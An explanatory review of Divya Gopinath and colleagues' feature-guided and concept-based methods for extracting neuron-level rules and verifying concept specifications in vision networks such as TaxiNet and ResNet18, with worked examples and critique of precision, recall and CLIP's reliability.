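# Divya Gopinath on feature-guided and concept-based analysis of neural networks

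## Gopinath's work and the problem of specifying vision networks

Feature-guided analysis (2023) and concept-based analysis (2024) describe what a neural network does with images in terms a person would use. "Feature" and "concept" both mean a property of an image that a person can name, such as "shadow", "center-line" or "wheels". The methods apply to perception networks, which turn camera images into labels, detections or measurements. These networks learn from example images, and nobody writes down the logic they end up with. But engineers who want to put one into an aircraft or a car work from written requirements about pedestrians, runways and weather. Both methods connect the words in a requirement to the numbers inside the network, so that an engineer can check the network against the requirement.

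Divya Gopinath, who co-authored the papers on both methods, works for the contractor KBR Inc. at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Gopinath belongs to NASA's Robust Software Engineering group, which develops automated ways of checking the agency's mission software, and was a conference chair of NASA Formal Methods 2024. Gopinath's most frequent collaborator is Corina Păsăreanu, of KBR, NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University. Păsăreanu's talk *SafeDNN* lists the two of them, with "many students and collaborators", as the members of a NASA project on making neural networks safe, robust and interpretable. Ravi Mangal of Carnegie Mellon joined them on the two central papers, *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* by Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues (2023) and *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024). Many of the test cases come from aviation.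 Gopinath's talk *Understanding and Verifying Neural Networks* (2021) listed networks that give turn advice to unmanned aircraft and networks that track a center-line. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), with co-authors at Boeing and the University of York, studies an experimental system that guides airplanes along taxiways from camera images.

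### Requirements and pixels

Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, call the underlying problem a "semantic gap". Their example is a requirement for an autonomous vehicle: "Always detect pedestrians". People write such requirements in ordinary language, while the network receives raw pixels and processes them by a logic that nobody can read. An engineer therefore has trouble tracing the network's behavior back to the requirement, and this hampers testing, debugging, monitoring and verification alike. (The same paper proposes two sets of tools, REACT and SemaLens, to narrow the gap.)

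Translating the sentence into mathematics does not help, because the translation would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. A color image of 1920 by 1200 pixels is a list of almost seven million numbers. A formal version of the requirement has the form "for every image that contains a pedestrian, the network reports one", and its first half needs a formula over those numbers that is true of exactly the images with a pedestrian in them. Pedestrians vary in size, pose, clothing and lighting. A formula that covered them all would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which would make the network unnecessary. *Generate and Verify* (2020) concludes more generally that, beyond robustness and closely related properties, most of what one would want to verify about perception systems has no formal statement.

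Vision networks are hard to specify because they take images as input, a problem that not all neural networks share. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, can run on networks with a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, such as the distance to the other aircraft or its speed. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) could therefore write the system's requirements as ranges of input values. If the distance, the two angles and the two speeds lie within given bounds, the network must advise "clear of conflict".

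For images, verification has mostly settled for a property that mentions no content at all. A network *F* is locally robust at an image *x*, with radius ε, if

*F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε.

In other words, no change to the pixels of size ε or less alters the output. The definition requires only an image and a way of measuring distance, which makes it suitable for proof. It also addresses a real danger, since changes too small for a person to notice can flip a network's answer. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), part of Gopinath's early work, checked networks for robustness to such changes. *VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, including Gopinath) describes previous verification efforts as "mainly focused on checking local robustness". Yet local robustness is a poor substitute for the requirement. A detector that misses a pedestrian in a photograph,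 and still misses them under every small change to the pixels, is locally robust at that photograph.

*Generate and Verify* works around the problem by adding a decoder, a function that draws an image from a few meaningful parameters such as the distance to a line, so that a proof can range over those parameters. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave images out of the analysis by replacing the camera and the network with a probabilistic model, built from counts of how often the network mistakes one answer for another on a representative set of images. Conclusions from either approach hold only as far as the decoder or the image set matches real conditions, and neither approach describes what the network extracts from an image. *RBT4DNN* (2025) instead writes requirements in terms of named features from a fixed glossary. One of its requirements for a digit classifier is that if "the digit is a 2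 and has very low height", the network should label it as 2. Someone must still determine whether an image has the feature, and such a requirement does not establish whether the network represents that feature internally.

### A network in miniature

Gopinath's methods analyze what happens inside a network, which consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it then outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. The neuron is "on" if its activation is above zero and "off" if it is zero.

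The toy network takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. In its first hidden layer, neuron A computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and neuron B computes *x*₁ + *x*₂. For the input (1, −1), their activations are 2 and 0, so A is on and B is off. The second hidden layer turns (2, 0) into (1, 0), and the output layer turns (1, 0) into two scores, 1 and −1. The network predicts the class with the higher score, which is class 1. Engineers often divide larger networks into an encoder, which turns an image into an internal vector called the embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into an output. If we divide the toy network after its second hidden layer, the embedding of this input is (1, 0).

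Now consider the rule "if A is on and B is off, the network predicts class 1". One can prove it by hand. If A is on, *x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive, and if B is off, it contributes nothing. The two scores then come out as 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and −0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂), of which the score for class 1 is always the larger. For big networks a proof may be out of reach, and researchers measure a rule on data instead. The 2019 paper uses five inputs:

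| Input | A | B | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying its conditions that also have the outcome it predicts. Two inputs satisfy "A on, B off", and both belong to class 1, so precision is 100%. Recall is the share of inputs with the predicted outcome that satisfy the rule's conditions. Three inputs belong to class 1, and two of them satisfy the rule, so recall is 67%. All three satisfy the looser rule "A on", but so does (4, 3), which is not in class 1, so that rule has 100% recall and 75% precision.

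### Prophecy: rules without names

Prophecy, the tool that grew out of the 2019 paper, finds such rules automatically. The user chooses a layer and a property of the output, typically that the network predicts a certain class. Prophecy runs the network on a set of inputs and records, for each one, the layer's activations and whether the property holds. It then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about single neurons. Each path through the tree gives a list of conditions on neurons. Prophecy keeps only the paths whose training inputs all have the same outcome, so every rule has 100% precision on the training data, and held-out data provide a more informative test. The original rules considered only whether each neuron was on or off. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe a version that also allows thresholds on the activations and has a built-in link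 to a solver, a program that tries to prove a rule or find a counterexample.

On ACAS Xu, the rules made difficult proofs easier. Gopinath and colleagues took one of the system's 45 networks and found a rule at its fifth layer that covered 109,417 of 384,221 inputs. They then split a requirement into two smaller claims: that the relevant inputs satisfy the rule's conditions, and that those conditions lead to the right advice. One proof took 7 minutes instead of 31. Another, on which the solver had timed out after 12 hours, was completed as a set of parallel jobs, the longest of which took 2 hours and 10 minutes. But to get the seven-minute proof, they had to constrain 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, so the rule they proved was stricter than the one the tree had learned.

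Results on images are more mixed. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, Gopinath and colleagues report a rule for the digit 5 with 100% precision and 78% recall on held-out images, and the solver proved this rule in 15 seconds. A rule for the digit 2 had 95% precision but only 18% recall, and the solver ruled out only six of the nine wrong answers before timing out on the other three. The proofs apply only to inputs whose pixels and activations stay within the range found in the training images that satisfy the rule. If a proof fails, the procedure narrows this region, if necessary to a single image, where the proof is certain to succeed.

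In the same paper, Gopinath and colleagues try Prophecy on CLIP, a much larger model that places images and texts in one vector space and can label an image by finding the closest caption. They used 497 images, with 263,168 activations each, to predict when CLIP would correctly tell cars from trucks. The rule for correct answers had 67% precision on held-out images. They see potential in this, but their figures imply that CLIP was right on 100 of the 149 held-out images, so a rule that picked images at random would have had the same precision.

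A rule of this kind, such as a condition on neurons 31, 12 and 13, can reliably predict the network's own output without showing an engineer what those neurons respond to. The 2019 paper suggests that the patterns could capture features that images have in common, and Păsăreanu's talk attaches phrases such as "tilt to the right" and "thick boundary" to groups of digits that share a pattern. A person came up with those phrases by looking at the pictures, and Prophecy had no step at the time for testing whether they were correct.

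### Scene features: names without neurons

Edward Kim, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Seshia (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, started instead from terms that describe the scene. They described traffic scenes in Scenic, a programming language for generating random scenes, and rendered them with the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The simulator supplied the hour, the weather and the model, color and position of each car, so nobody had to label the images by hand. For each of four scenarios, they ran a car detector called SqueezeDet on 950 images, marked each result as correct or incorrect, and learned rules that predict the result from the scene. They tested the rules on another 950 images.

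In one scenario, a car cuts in across a striped traffic island. The detector was correct on 65.3% of these images, but on 89.4% of those in which the other car was more than about 11 meters away. The error rate rose from 34.7% overall to 87.2% on newly generated scenes that met three conditions, including that the car was within 8.84 meters and of one particular model. This is useful to a developer because one would expect nearby cars to be easier to detect. Some rules were weaker. In a scenario where one car hides another, the best failure rule raised the error rate only from 27.7% to 44.9%. The camera's location and heading were also fixed within each scenario, and the game sometimes added unrequested pedestrians that the researchers could not remove.

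Edward Kim and colleagues did use the network's internals at one point, dividing the correct and incorrect images into finer groups by Prophecy-style activation patterns before learning the rules. This produced the most precise rules for correct detection in all four scenarios, but for failures it tended to do worse than ignoring the internals. The finished rules refer only to the scene. A developer can learn from them that nearby cars are a risk, but not whether the encoder misses the car or the head misuses the encoder's output. The rules also rely on a simulator to supply the features, which ordinary photographs don't come with.

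### Concepts as directions

Been Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues had already found a way to attach names to activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced their method, the concept activation vector. To define "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, records the activations that both sets produce at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the direction of "striped" in activation space. The analyst can then compute the share of zebra images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". In one test, as few as 30 pictures per concept were enough. Any set of images yields a vector, even a meaningless one, so Been Kim and colleagues repeat the training against different random photographs, typically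 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores are not consistent. The method measures how much a concept influences a class, but a requirement needs a condition that is true or false of a given image. The 2023 work obtains such conditions by replacing output classes with named features in Prophecy's rules, while the 2024 work compares the strengths of concepts that it defines through text instead of collected photographs.

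## Extracting rules for visual features from neuron activations

Feature-guided analysis learns Prophecy-style rules for properties of the image, such as a shadow on the runway. In the 2023 paper, Gopinath and colleagues expect such rules to exist because the early layers of a vision network typically pick out image features. The dense layers near the output, where each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, then turn those features into a decision.

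### From labeled images to a rule

The algorithm needs a trained network, one of its layers, and a small set of images that someone has labeled by whether the feature is present. As in Prophecy, it records the layer's activations for each image and fits a decision tree to them, here to separate the images with the feature from those without it.

Suppose we have 20 runway images, ten of them with a shadow, and a layer with two neurons, P and Q. The tree first splits the images by whether P is at most 0.7, then splits each group again by Q. This gives four end groups, or leaves:

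| Conditions | With shadow | Without shadow | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≤ 0.7 and Q ≤ 0.3 | 6 | 0 | shadow present |
| P ≤ 0.7 and Q > 0.3 | 0 | 5 | shadow absent |
| P > 0.7 and Q ≤ 1.2 | 4 | 1 | none |
| P > 0.7 and Q > 1.2 | 0 | 4 | shadow absent |

The leaf with four shadow images and one image without a shadow is impure. A rule based on it would be wrong for one of those five images, so the algorithm discards the leaf. A new image with P = 0.9 and Q = 0.8 falls into this leaf and remains unclassified. As with Prophecy, the remaining rules are necessarily precise on the images they came from, so testing them requires separate validation images. The "shadow present" rule covers six of the ten shadow images, so its recall is 60%.

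Each rule describes a box in the space of activations. For every neuron *N*ⱼ in the layer, it sets a lower and an upper bound:

*v*ⱼᴸ ≤ *N*ⱼ(*x*) ≤ *v*ⱼᵁ.

With two neurons, the box is a rectangle, which may be unbounded on some sides. Neurons not on the path through the tree can take any value. A tree usually yields several boxes for the same feature, and Gopinath and colleagues often used only the one with the highest recall, which leaves the feature's presence undetermined for even more images.

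### Runway images

The main case study concerns TaxiNet, a network that uses runway images from an airplane's camera to estimate the nose's distance from the center-line and the airplane's heading angle. The version studied has 24 layers, including three dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons before the output. Domain experts counted an estimate as correct if it was within 1 meter and 5 degrees of the true values. On the test images, the average errors were 0.366 meters and 1.645 degrees.

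Gopinath and colleagues worked with the experts to choose ten features: center-line, shadow, skid marks, position, heading, time of day, weather, visibility, intersections and objects. They labeled 450 test images by hand, which exposed gaps in the data. All the images showed a cloudy day with high visibility, and the only objects on the runway were its lights. A decision tree can't learn to tell day from night without night images, and the published rules cover only five of the ten features.

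Half of the labeled images served to extract the rules and the other half to validate them. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) reprint the validation results in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks: A Replication Study*:

| Feature | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center-line present | 93.0 | 100.0 | 4 |
| Center-line absent | 100.0 | 12.0 | 2 |
| Shadow present | 100.0 | 69.2 | 3 |
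| Shadow absent | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3 |
| Dark skid marks | 94.4 | 43.5 | 2 |
| Light skid marks | 93.4 | 95.0 | 4 |
| No skid marks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Position left | 100.0 | 75.2 | 3 |
| Position right | 92.3 | 95.1 | 3 |
| Position on the line | 13.5 | 45.5 | 6 |
| Heading away | 62.2 | 90.6 | 3 |
| Heading towards | 73.9 | 16.5 | 7 |

The shadow rules are the most interesting successes because TaxiNet has no output for shadows. It reports position and heading, so one would expect its last layers to contain information about those. The frequency of the features does not explain the rules' high precision. If the rules for "present" and "absent" were unrelated to a feature, their precisions would match the shares of images with and without it, and would add up to about 100%. They add up to 197% for shadows and 193% for the center-line.

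Other rules failed. Of the images that satisfied the rule for an airplane on the center-line, only 13.5% showed one there. The rule for "no skid marks" was wrong every time it applied. Formica, Gregis and colleagues point out that only five of the images used for extraction had satisfied that rule, which is very little to learn from.

Gopinath and colleagues also made heat maps of the pixels that most affected the neurons in a rule. For "center-line present", the map highlighted the center-line, and for the shadow and skid rules, it highlighted the shadow of the airplane's nose and the skid marks. In images without a center-line, the researchers could not tell what information the network was using.

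They then used the two center-line rules to label the 2,000 test images and checked some of the labels by eye. 1,822 images satisfied the "present" rule and 79 satisfied the "absent" rule, so at least 99 satisfied neither. If the "present" rule was as precise here as on the validation images, about 128 of those 1,822 images had no center-line.

These labels let researchers compare the network's performance on images with and without a feature. A large share of TaxiNet's estimates for images with shadows or dark skid marks fell outside the experts' limits. Gopinath and colleagues suggest using the rules to find more such images and retraining the network on them. TaxiNet also had trouble when the center-line was missing, which is to be expected because its task is to measure the distance to that line.

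They therefore treat a visible center-line as part of the operational design domain, the conditions under which engineers intend the system to work, and propose a run-time guard to enforce it. The guard could reject images that satisfy the "absent" rule, but only 12% of the validation images without a center-line satisfied that rule. Accepting only images that satisfy the "present" rule would be safer. On the 2,000 test images, this guard would reject 178 images instead of 79, though it would still accept the estimated 128 without a center-line. Păsăreanu and colleagues experimented with a different guard for TaxiNet. It uses Prophecy rules from 5,554 test inputs to predict invalid outputs without using any named feature.

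### Street scenes

For the second case study, Gopinath and colleagues trained YOLOv4-Tiny, an object detection network, on nuImages, a public collection of 93,000 images taken from cars in city traffic. Each object in nuImages is labeled with a class and often with attributes, such as whether a vehicle is parked, so the team did not have to label features by hand. They used 2,000 images to extract rules and another 2,000 to validate them.

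According to the paper's text, these rules have a precision of 69% to 74% and contain 10 to 25 conditions. The results table, as the replication study reprints it, shows wider ranges, with precision of 77% for "pedestrian absent" and 91% for "vehicle present", and 29 conditions in one rule. Average precision is 74% and average recall is 32%.

The 91% is probably partly due to how common vehicles are in street scenes. Still, the precisions for "present" and "absent" add up to between 141% and 160% for each of the four features, so the rules carry information about the images. They are also short, given the 798,720 neurons in the chosen layer. But with about 400 neurons for every extraction image, a tree can easily find some that separate the labels by chance. This may explain part of the drop from 100% precision on the extraction images to 74% on new ones.

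### Turning a requirement into a proof

A rule lets an engineer replace a description of the scene in a requirement with a condition that a computer can check. For example, the requirement "if the airplane is left of the center-line, the network must report a position on the left" can be rewritten using the rule for "position left". It becomes "if the values of these three neurons lie within these ranges, the network must report a position on the left". Both halves now refer to numbers in the network, so an off-the-shelf verifier can search for a counterexample or prove that there is none. Because TaxiNet's rules apply to layers close to the output, the verifier has to analyze only the few layers that remain.

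The 2023 paper proposed this step and named Marabou as a verifier for the proofs, but left them to future work. Engineers could use the same tools to check whether the boxes of two features overlap. An overlap might reveal that the network has learned a spurious link between the features.

Such a proof would cover exactly the images whose activations fall inside the box, so the rule's recall determines how much of the requirement is covered. The rule for "center-line absent" has a recall of 12%, so a proof over its box would leave out about 88% of the images without a center-line. A proof of "Always detect pedestrians" that used the "pedestrian present" rule from the street scenes would leave out 65% of the images with pedestrians. Low precision is less of a problem. It adds images that the requirement does not concern, which can make the proof fail but cannot make a successful proof less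 complete. Yet the algorithm favors precision over recall, because it keeps only pure leaves.

The size of the boxes may also make verification harder, because a verifier has to consider every combination of activations in a box. This includes combinations that no real image produces, any of which may be a counterexample. The TaxiNet rules constrain at most seven neurons, whereas the seven-minute proof for ACAS Xu required constraints on almost every neuron in the layer.

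### A replication on digits and lymphoma images

Formica, Gregis and colleagues wanted to test the method independently but could not rerun the original experiments. The code was not public, and the TaxiNet benchmark belongs to Boeing, where one of the 2023 paper's authors worked. For the street scenes, they had neither the trained network nor the list of the 4,000 images. So they wrote their own version, based on Prophecy's code, and applied it to two public datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits. The lymphoma dataset contains 374 microscope images of three types of the disease, which they cut into more than half a million small patches.

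Their rules were far more precise than the original ones. Average precision on test images was 99.63% for the digits and 99.37% for the lymphoma patches, compared with 76.65% for TaxiNet and 74.25% for the street scenes. Average recall was 60.30% and 46.08%.

However, the task in these experiments is easier. Most of the "features" are classes that the network itself predicts, such as "digit 5", or unions of those classes, such as "2 or 7". "Line" means 1, 4 or 7, and "circle" means 0, 6, 8 or 9. Formica, Gregis and colleagues also removed misclassified digits before building the trees, so each remaining image shows a 5 exactly when the network predicts 5. A rule for "digit 5" therefore predicts the network's own output, which Prophecy already did. Six of the ten single-digit rules begin with a threshold on the score that the network computes for that digit.

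The lymphoma study has a similar problem. The dataset gives a diagnosis for each whole image but not for its patches, some of which may show no sign of disease. Formica, Gregis and colleagues therefore kept only the patches that an existing classifier scored above 95% for one of the three types. This removes the doubtful cases, on which a rule would be most likely to fail. The results confirm that short conditions on neurons can predict a network's confident answers, but they provide little evidence about features like shadows, which are not among the network's outputs.

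In the study, recall varied widely with the network and its training data, while precision hardly changed. On the digits, average recall was 60.30% for one network, 76.41% for another and 82.26% for a third. Recall for "line" rose from 28.73% on the first network to 89.75% on the third. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, raised average recall on the lymphoma patches from 46.08% to 83.98%. Networks with the same design had recall between 67.43% and 90.06% when trained on different portions of the lymphoma data. An engineer who retrains a network would therefore have to extract and validate the rules again.

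Formica, Gregis and colleagues also tried all 375 combinations of two, three or four digits as features. The best rule, for "0 or 6", had a recall of 97.91%. The rule for "1 or 6" had a higher recall than the rule for "6 or 9" (93.82% against 87.78%), although 6 and 9 look more alike to a person. They take such results as a sign that the network does not reason as people do. They may be right, but the gap is only six percentage points, and retraining the same network on different data changed the average recall by up to ten points.

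They conclude that the method suits safety-critical work, where precision matters most. Precision does matter most for some uses, such as collecting images that show a given feature, but missed cases are more dangerous than false positives when proving a requirement or rejecting unsuitable images.

### Combining rules to raise recall

Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, address the low recall by using several leaves of the tree instead of one. An ensemble reports the feature if an image satisfies any of its rules. Since each image ends up in exactly one leaf, no image satisfies two rules from the same tree, and the recall of an ensemble *E* is the sum of the recalls of its rules:

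Recall(*E*) = Recall(*R*₁) + Recall(*R*₂) + … + Recall(*R*ₙ).

In their example, 4,000 test images have the feature. One rule covers 2,900 of them, a recall of 72.5%, and another covers the remaining 1,100, a recall of 27.5%. Together they cover every image with the feature, but the first rule also applies to 31 images without it, and the second to 221. The precision of the pair is therefore about 94%, compared with 98.9% for the first rule alone.

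The user decides how many rules to combine. The options are to take a fixed number of rules with the highest recall, to add rules until recall on the training images passes a threshold, or to take all rules with above-average recall. Formica and colleagues recommend the ten best rules as a compromise. They tested this on the first digit network and on both lymphoma networks:

| Network | Precision, one rule (%) | Precision, ten rules (%) | Recall, one rule (%) | Recall, ten rules (%) |
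|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.72 | 98.83 | 59.55 | 85.31 |
| Lymphoma | 99.59 | 98.91 | 53.86 | 84.68 |
| Lymphoma, with dropout | 99.63 | 98.24 | 88.84 | 98.72 |

For this study they put the misclassified digits back into the data. The precision of the single rules stayed above 99%, so leaving those images out was not the main reason for the high precision in 2025. However, the features were the same classes and unions of classes as before, and the lymphoma data again included only patches with confident classifications. Gopinath co-authored the accompanying code and data package.

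The gain in recall requires much longer descriptions. On the digit network, a single rule has about 20 conditions on average, while an ensemble built to reach 95% recall on the training images has about 780, too many for an engineer to read as an explanation. A verifier could still check an ensemble one rule at a time, but ten rules would require ten proofs, and on the digit network those ten rules would still miss about 15% of the images with the feature.

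## Stating and checking concept specifications with a vision-language model

A feature rule needs labeled images of its feature, and for many new images it doesn't determine whether the feature is present. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, by Mangal, Narodytska, Gopinath and colleagues, avoids both problems by using CLIP, a model of images and captions. An engineer defines a concept by typing its name, and CLIP then scores every image for that concept.

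### The language

The paper introduces a small logical language called Con_spec, which has two kinds of basic statement. The statement predict(truck) is true of an image if the network classifies the image as a truck. The statement wheels > ears, a strength predicate, is true of an image if "wheels" scores higher than "ears" for it. Engineers can join such statements with "not", "and" and "or", which is enough to express "if … then". For example, they can write:

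predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

This means that whenever the network predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" is stronger in the image than "ears".

Whether the specification is true depends on the network, the image and the concept representation map (the function that computes how strongly a concept is present in an image). A network satisfies a specification over an input scope if the specification is true of every input in that scope. Ordinary testing can check this when the scope is a list of test images, but a continuous region requires a proof.

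Because the specification compares two concepts, the engineer doesn't have to choose the score at which an image counts as containing wheels. Con_spec also has the shorthand hasCon(wheels), which means that "wheels" outscores every other concept on a list, in practice a list of concepts irrelevant to the image. With it, an engineer can write requirements like "Always detect pedestrians", where the condition concerns the image and the conclusion concerns the network's output. But the published results are all for specifications like the truck example, where the condition concerns the output, so a network that never predicted "truck" would satisfy all the truck specifications.

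### From captions to scores

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Its training pushes the vectors for an image and its caption to point in similar directions. To find a direction for "metallic", Mangal and colleagues insert the word into about 70 caption templates, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average the resulting text vectors. They average because each wording gives a slightly different vector. The score of an image is the cosine of the angle between its vector *z* and the concept's vector *q*:

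cos(*z*, *q*) = *z*·*q* / (‖*z*‖ ‖*q*‖)

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Unlike a concept activation vector, this direction requires no example pictures.

So far, the score describes CLIP's view of the image and not that of the network under analysis. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, had found a way to connect the two. They take a vision network's embedding *w* and predict CLIP's vector for the same image with an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant:

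*z* = *Mw* + *d*

They choose *M* and *d* to minimize the average squared distance between the prediction and CLIP's actual vector over a set of training images. They keep the map this simple because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the embedding. For example, it could recognize wheels by itself, and the result would then reveal little about the network.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the scores on RIVAL10, a set of photographs labeled for properties such as "wings". Averaged over the properties, an image with a property scored higher than an image without it about 80% of the time.

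### Checking only the head

With these definitions, both kinds of basic statement depend on an image only through its embedding *w*, because the head computes the predicted class and the affine map computes the concept scores from *w*. Let *B* be an input scope and *f*ₑₙ꜀(*B*) the set of embeddings that the encoder produces from it. The paper's main theorem follows: the whole network satisfies a specification over *B* if and only if the head satisfies it over *f*ₑₙ꜀(*B*). The proof starts with the basic statements and extends the result to statements built from them with "not", "and" and "or".

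The theorem removes the encoder, which is most of the network, from the verification problem, and CLIP's image encoder as well. What remains is also mathematically simple. Written out, wheels > ears means:

*z*·*q*_wheels / (‖*z*‖ ‖*q*_wheels‖) > *z*·*q*_ears / (‖*z*‖ ‖*q*_ears‖)

The length ‖*z*‖ appears on both sides, so it cancels:

*z*·(*q*_wheels / ‖*q*_wheels‖ − *q*_ears / ‖*q*_ears‖) > 0

The expression in brackets is a fixed vector. Since *z* = *Mw* + *d*, the condition is a linear inequality in *w*. If the head is a single linear layer, "truck scores at least as high as every other class" is also a set of linear inequalities. A solver can then search a region for an embedding that the head classifies as a truck but for which "ears" scores at least as high as "wheels". Mangal and colleagues measure how badly a specification fails by having the solver maximize the violation, which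 is the amount by which "ears" exceeds "wheels" in the simplified inequality.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, a wheels score *w*₁ and an ears score *w*₂, and the head predicts "truck" when *w*₁ + *w*₂ is at least 2. If *w*₁ ranges from 1 to 4 and *w*₂ from 0 to 2, the solver finds the point (1, 2). The head predicts "truck" there because 1 + 2 = 3, but the ears score exceeds the wheels score by 1, the largest violation in these ranges. If *w*₁ ranges only from 2.5 to 4, it is always larger than *w*₂, so the property holds.

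The violation is the difference between the two cosines multiplied by the vector's length. At (1, 2), the cosines are about 0.45 for wheels and 0.89 for ears, and the length is √5, so the violation is 1. Longer vectors therefore produce larger violations even when the angles are the same.

### Trucks and cars in RIVAL10

For their case study, Mangal and colleagues analyzed ResNet18, an image classifier whose head is a single linear layer. It correctly classifies 96.73% of the test images in RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 images in ten classes. They used 18 of the dataset's labeled properties as concepts, and counted a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. For trucks, the relevant concepts were wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text. Pairing each of these six with each of the other twelve gives 72 strength predicates, such as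 metallic > tail. The total for all ten classes is 522.

The affine map from ResNet18 to CLIP had an *R*² of 0.786 on test images, so it left about a fifth of the variation in CLIP's vectors unexplained. In one example, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship, while CLIP classified it correctly. When CLIP's classifier received the mapped ResNet18 embedding, it also predicted "ship". Mangal and colleagues present this as evidence that the two spaces do not match perfectly. The repeated error is also a good sign, because a map for studying ResNet18 should preserve ResNet18's mistakes.

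The theorem leaves open how to describe the embeddings that real images produce. Mangal and colleagues approximated them with boxes like those of the feature rules, drawn over the embedding's 512 numbers. They tried three ways of drawing the boxes for a class:

- one box around all images that the network assigned to the class
- one box around only the correctly classified images
- several smaller boxes, each around the images that share a neuron pattern found by Prophecy's method (11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars)

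They checked only predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images. The solver, SCIP, took at most a few seconds per specification. For trucks, rectangular > patterned had the smallest violation in the large boxes, while wheels > colored-eyes had a large one. Leaving out misclassified images reduced the violation for every specification, and the smaller boxes generally reduced it further. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much as proofs of local robustness do. Two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes had no violations, but each contained a single input, so a proof over such a box shows no more than running the network on that image.

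They also analyzed CLIP itself as the classifier. Here each box extended a fixed number of standard deviations on either side of the class average. The solver found a counterexample to every specification, even in boxes that extended only a quarter of a standard deviation. The violations were about 0.3 in those boxes and grew to about 6 in boxes that extended two standard deviations.

As with feature rules, the counterexamples may be points that no real image produces. Suppose two truck images in the toy example have the embeddings (1.5, 0.5) and (4, 2). Both satisfy wheels > ears, but the smallest box around them also contains (1.5, 2), which combines a coordinate from each and violates that condition. With 512 dimensions, there are many more such combinations. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to describe the embeddings of realistic images exactly, and they suggest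 checking specifications at run time on the images the model receives.

A box can also miss most real images. If the 512 numbers varied independently and followed a normal distribution, about 95% of images would be within two standard deviations of the mean on any one of them, but only about four in 100 billion would be on all of them. Real embeddings are correlated, so the true share is higher. To check their boxes for CLIP, Mangal and colleagues generated pictures from the center of the car box and found recognizable car parts, but this is weak evidence of how many images of real cars the box contains.

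### How far to trust CLIP's scores

A proof of wheels > ears describes CLIP's scores, and it applies to actual wheels only if the scores track them. Mangal and colleagues reply that they validated the scores statistically, that they would not try to verify concepts that CLIP represents poorly, and that larger vision-language models should represent concepts better. To validate the scores, they measured how often test images of each class satisfied the expected predicates. They report consistently high rates for trucks, except for predicates involving "text".

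The results of the filter for the proofs are less favorable. In the experiments on CLIP, 37 of the 72 truck predicates remained, so each of the other 35 failed on at least 5% of the training images. At most 12 of those 35 involve "text". The validation also works at the level of classes. If the "wheels" direction responded to vehicles rather than to wheels, wheels > ears would still hold for every truck, including one whose wheels are out of the frame.

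Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, made the comparison image by image, using concept labels from experts, and the results varied greatly between datasets. According to the 2025 version of the paper, most of the vision-language models reached at least 53% precision and 58% recall on a dataset of birds. On Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects, CLIP was the best model, but its precision and recall were barely above 30%. CLIP has an easier task in Con_spec, where it compares concepts, such as wheels and ears on a truck, instead of deciding whether each of 42 concepts is present.

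Some concepts are also easier for CLIP than others. *SpaceVLM* (2025) reports that images of the same object class form compact, well-separated groups in CLIP's space. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) finds that CLIP handles concrete properties such as color better than comparative ones such as size. This is a problem for "tall" and "long", two of the six concepts relevant to trucks.

Another difficulty is that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space. If the vector for "wheels" is closer to the average image vector than the vector for "ears" is, "wheels" has an advantage whatever the image shows. The 2024 definition does not correct for this. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) correct for it by subtracting the average image vector from each image vector and the average text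 vector from each concept vector.

Requirements about where things are face a more fundamental problem. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) state conditions that an ideal shared space for images and texts should meet. They prove that no space that compares the two by cosine similarity can represent basic image content correctly and also represent spatial relations, negation or which property belongs to which object. Con_spec avoids part of this problem because it applies "not" and "and" outside CLIP, to scores that have already been computed. The 2024 paper suggests moving such connectives into the captions, but by this proof that would not work for "not". The limit on spatial relations would still affect a concept like "airplane left of the center-line".

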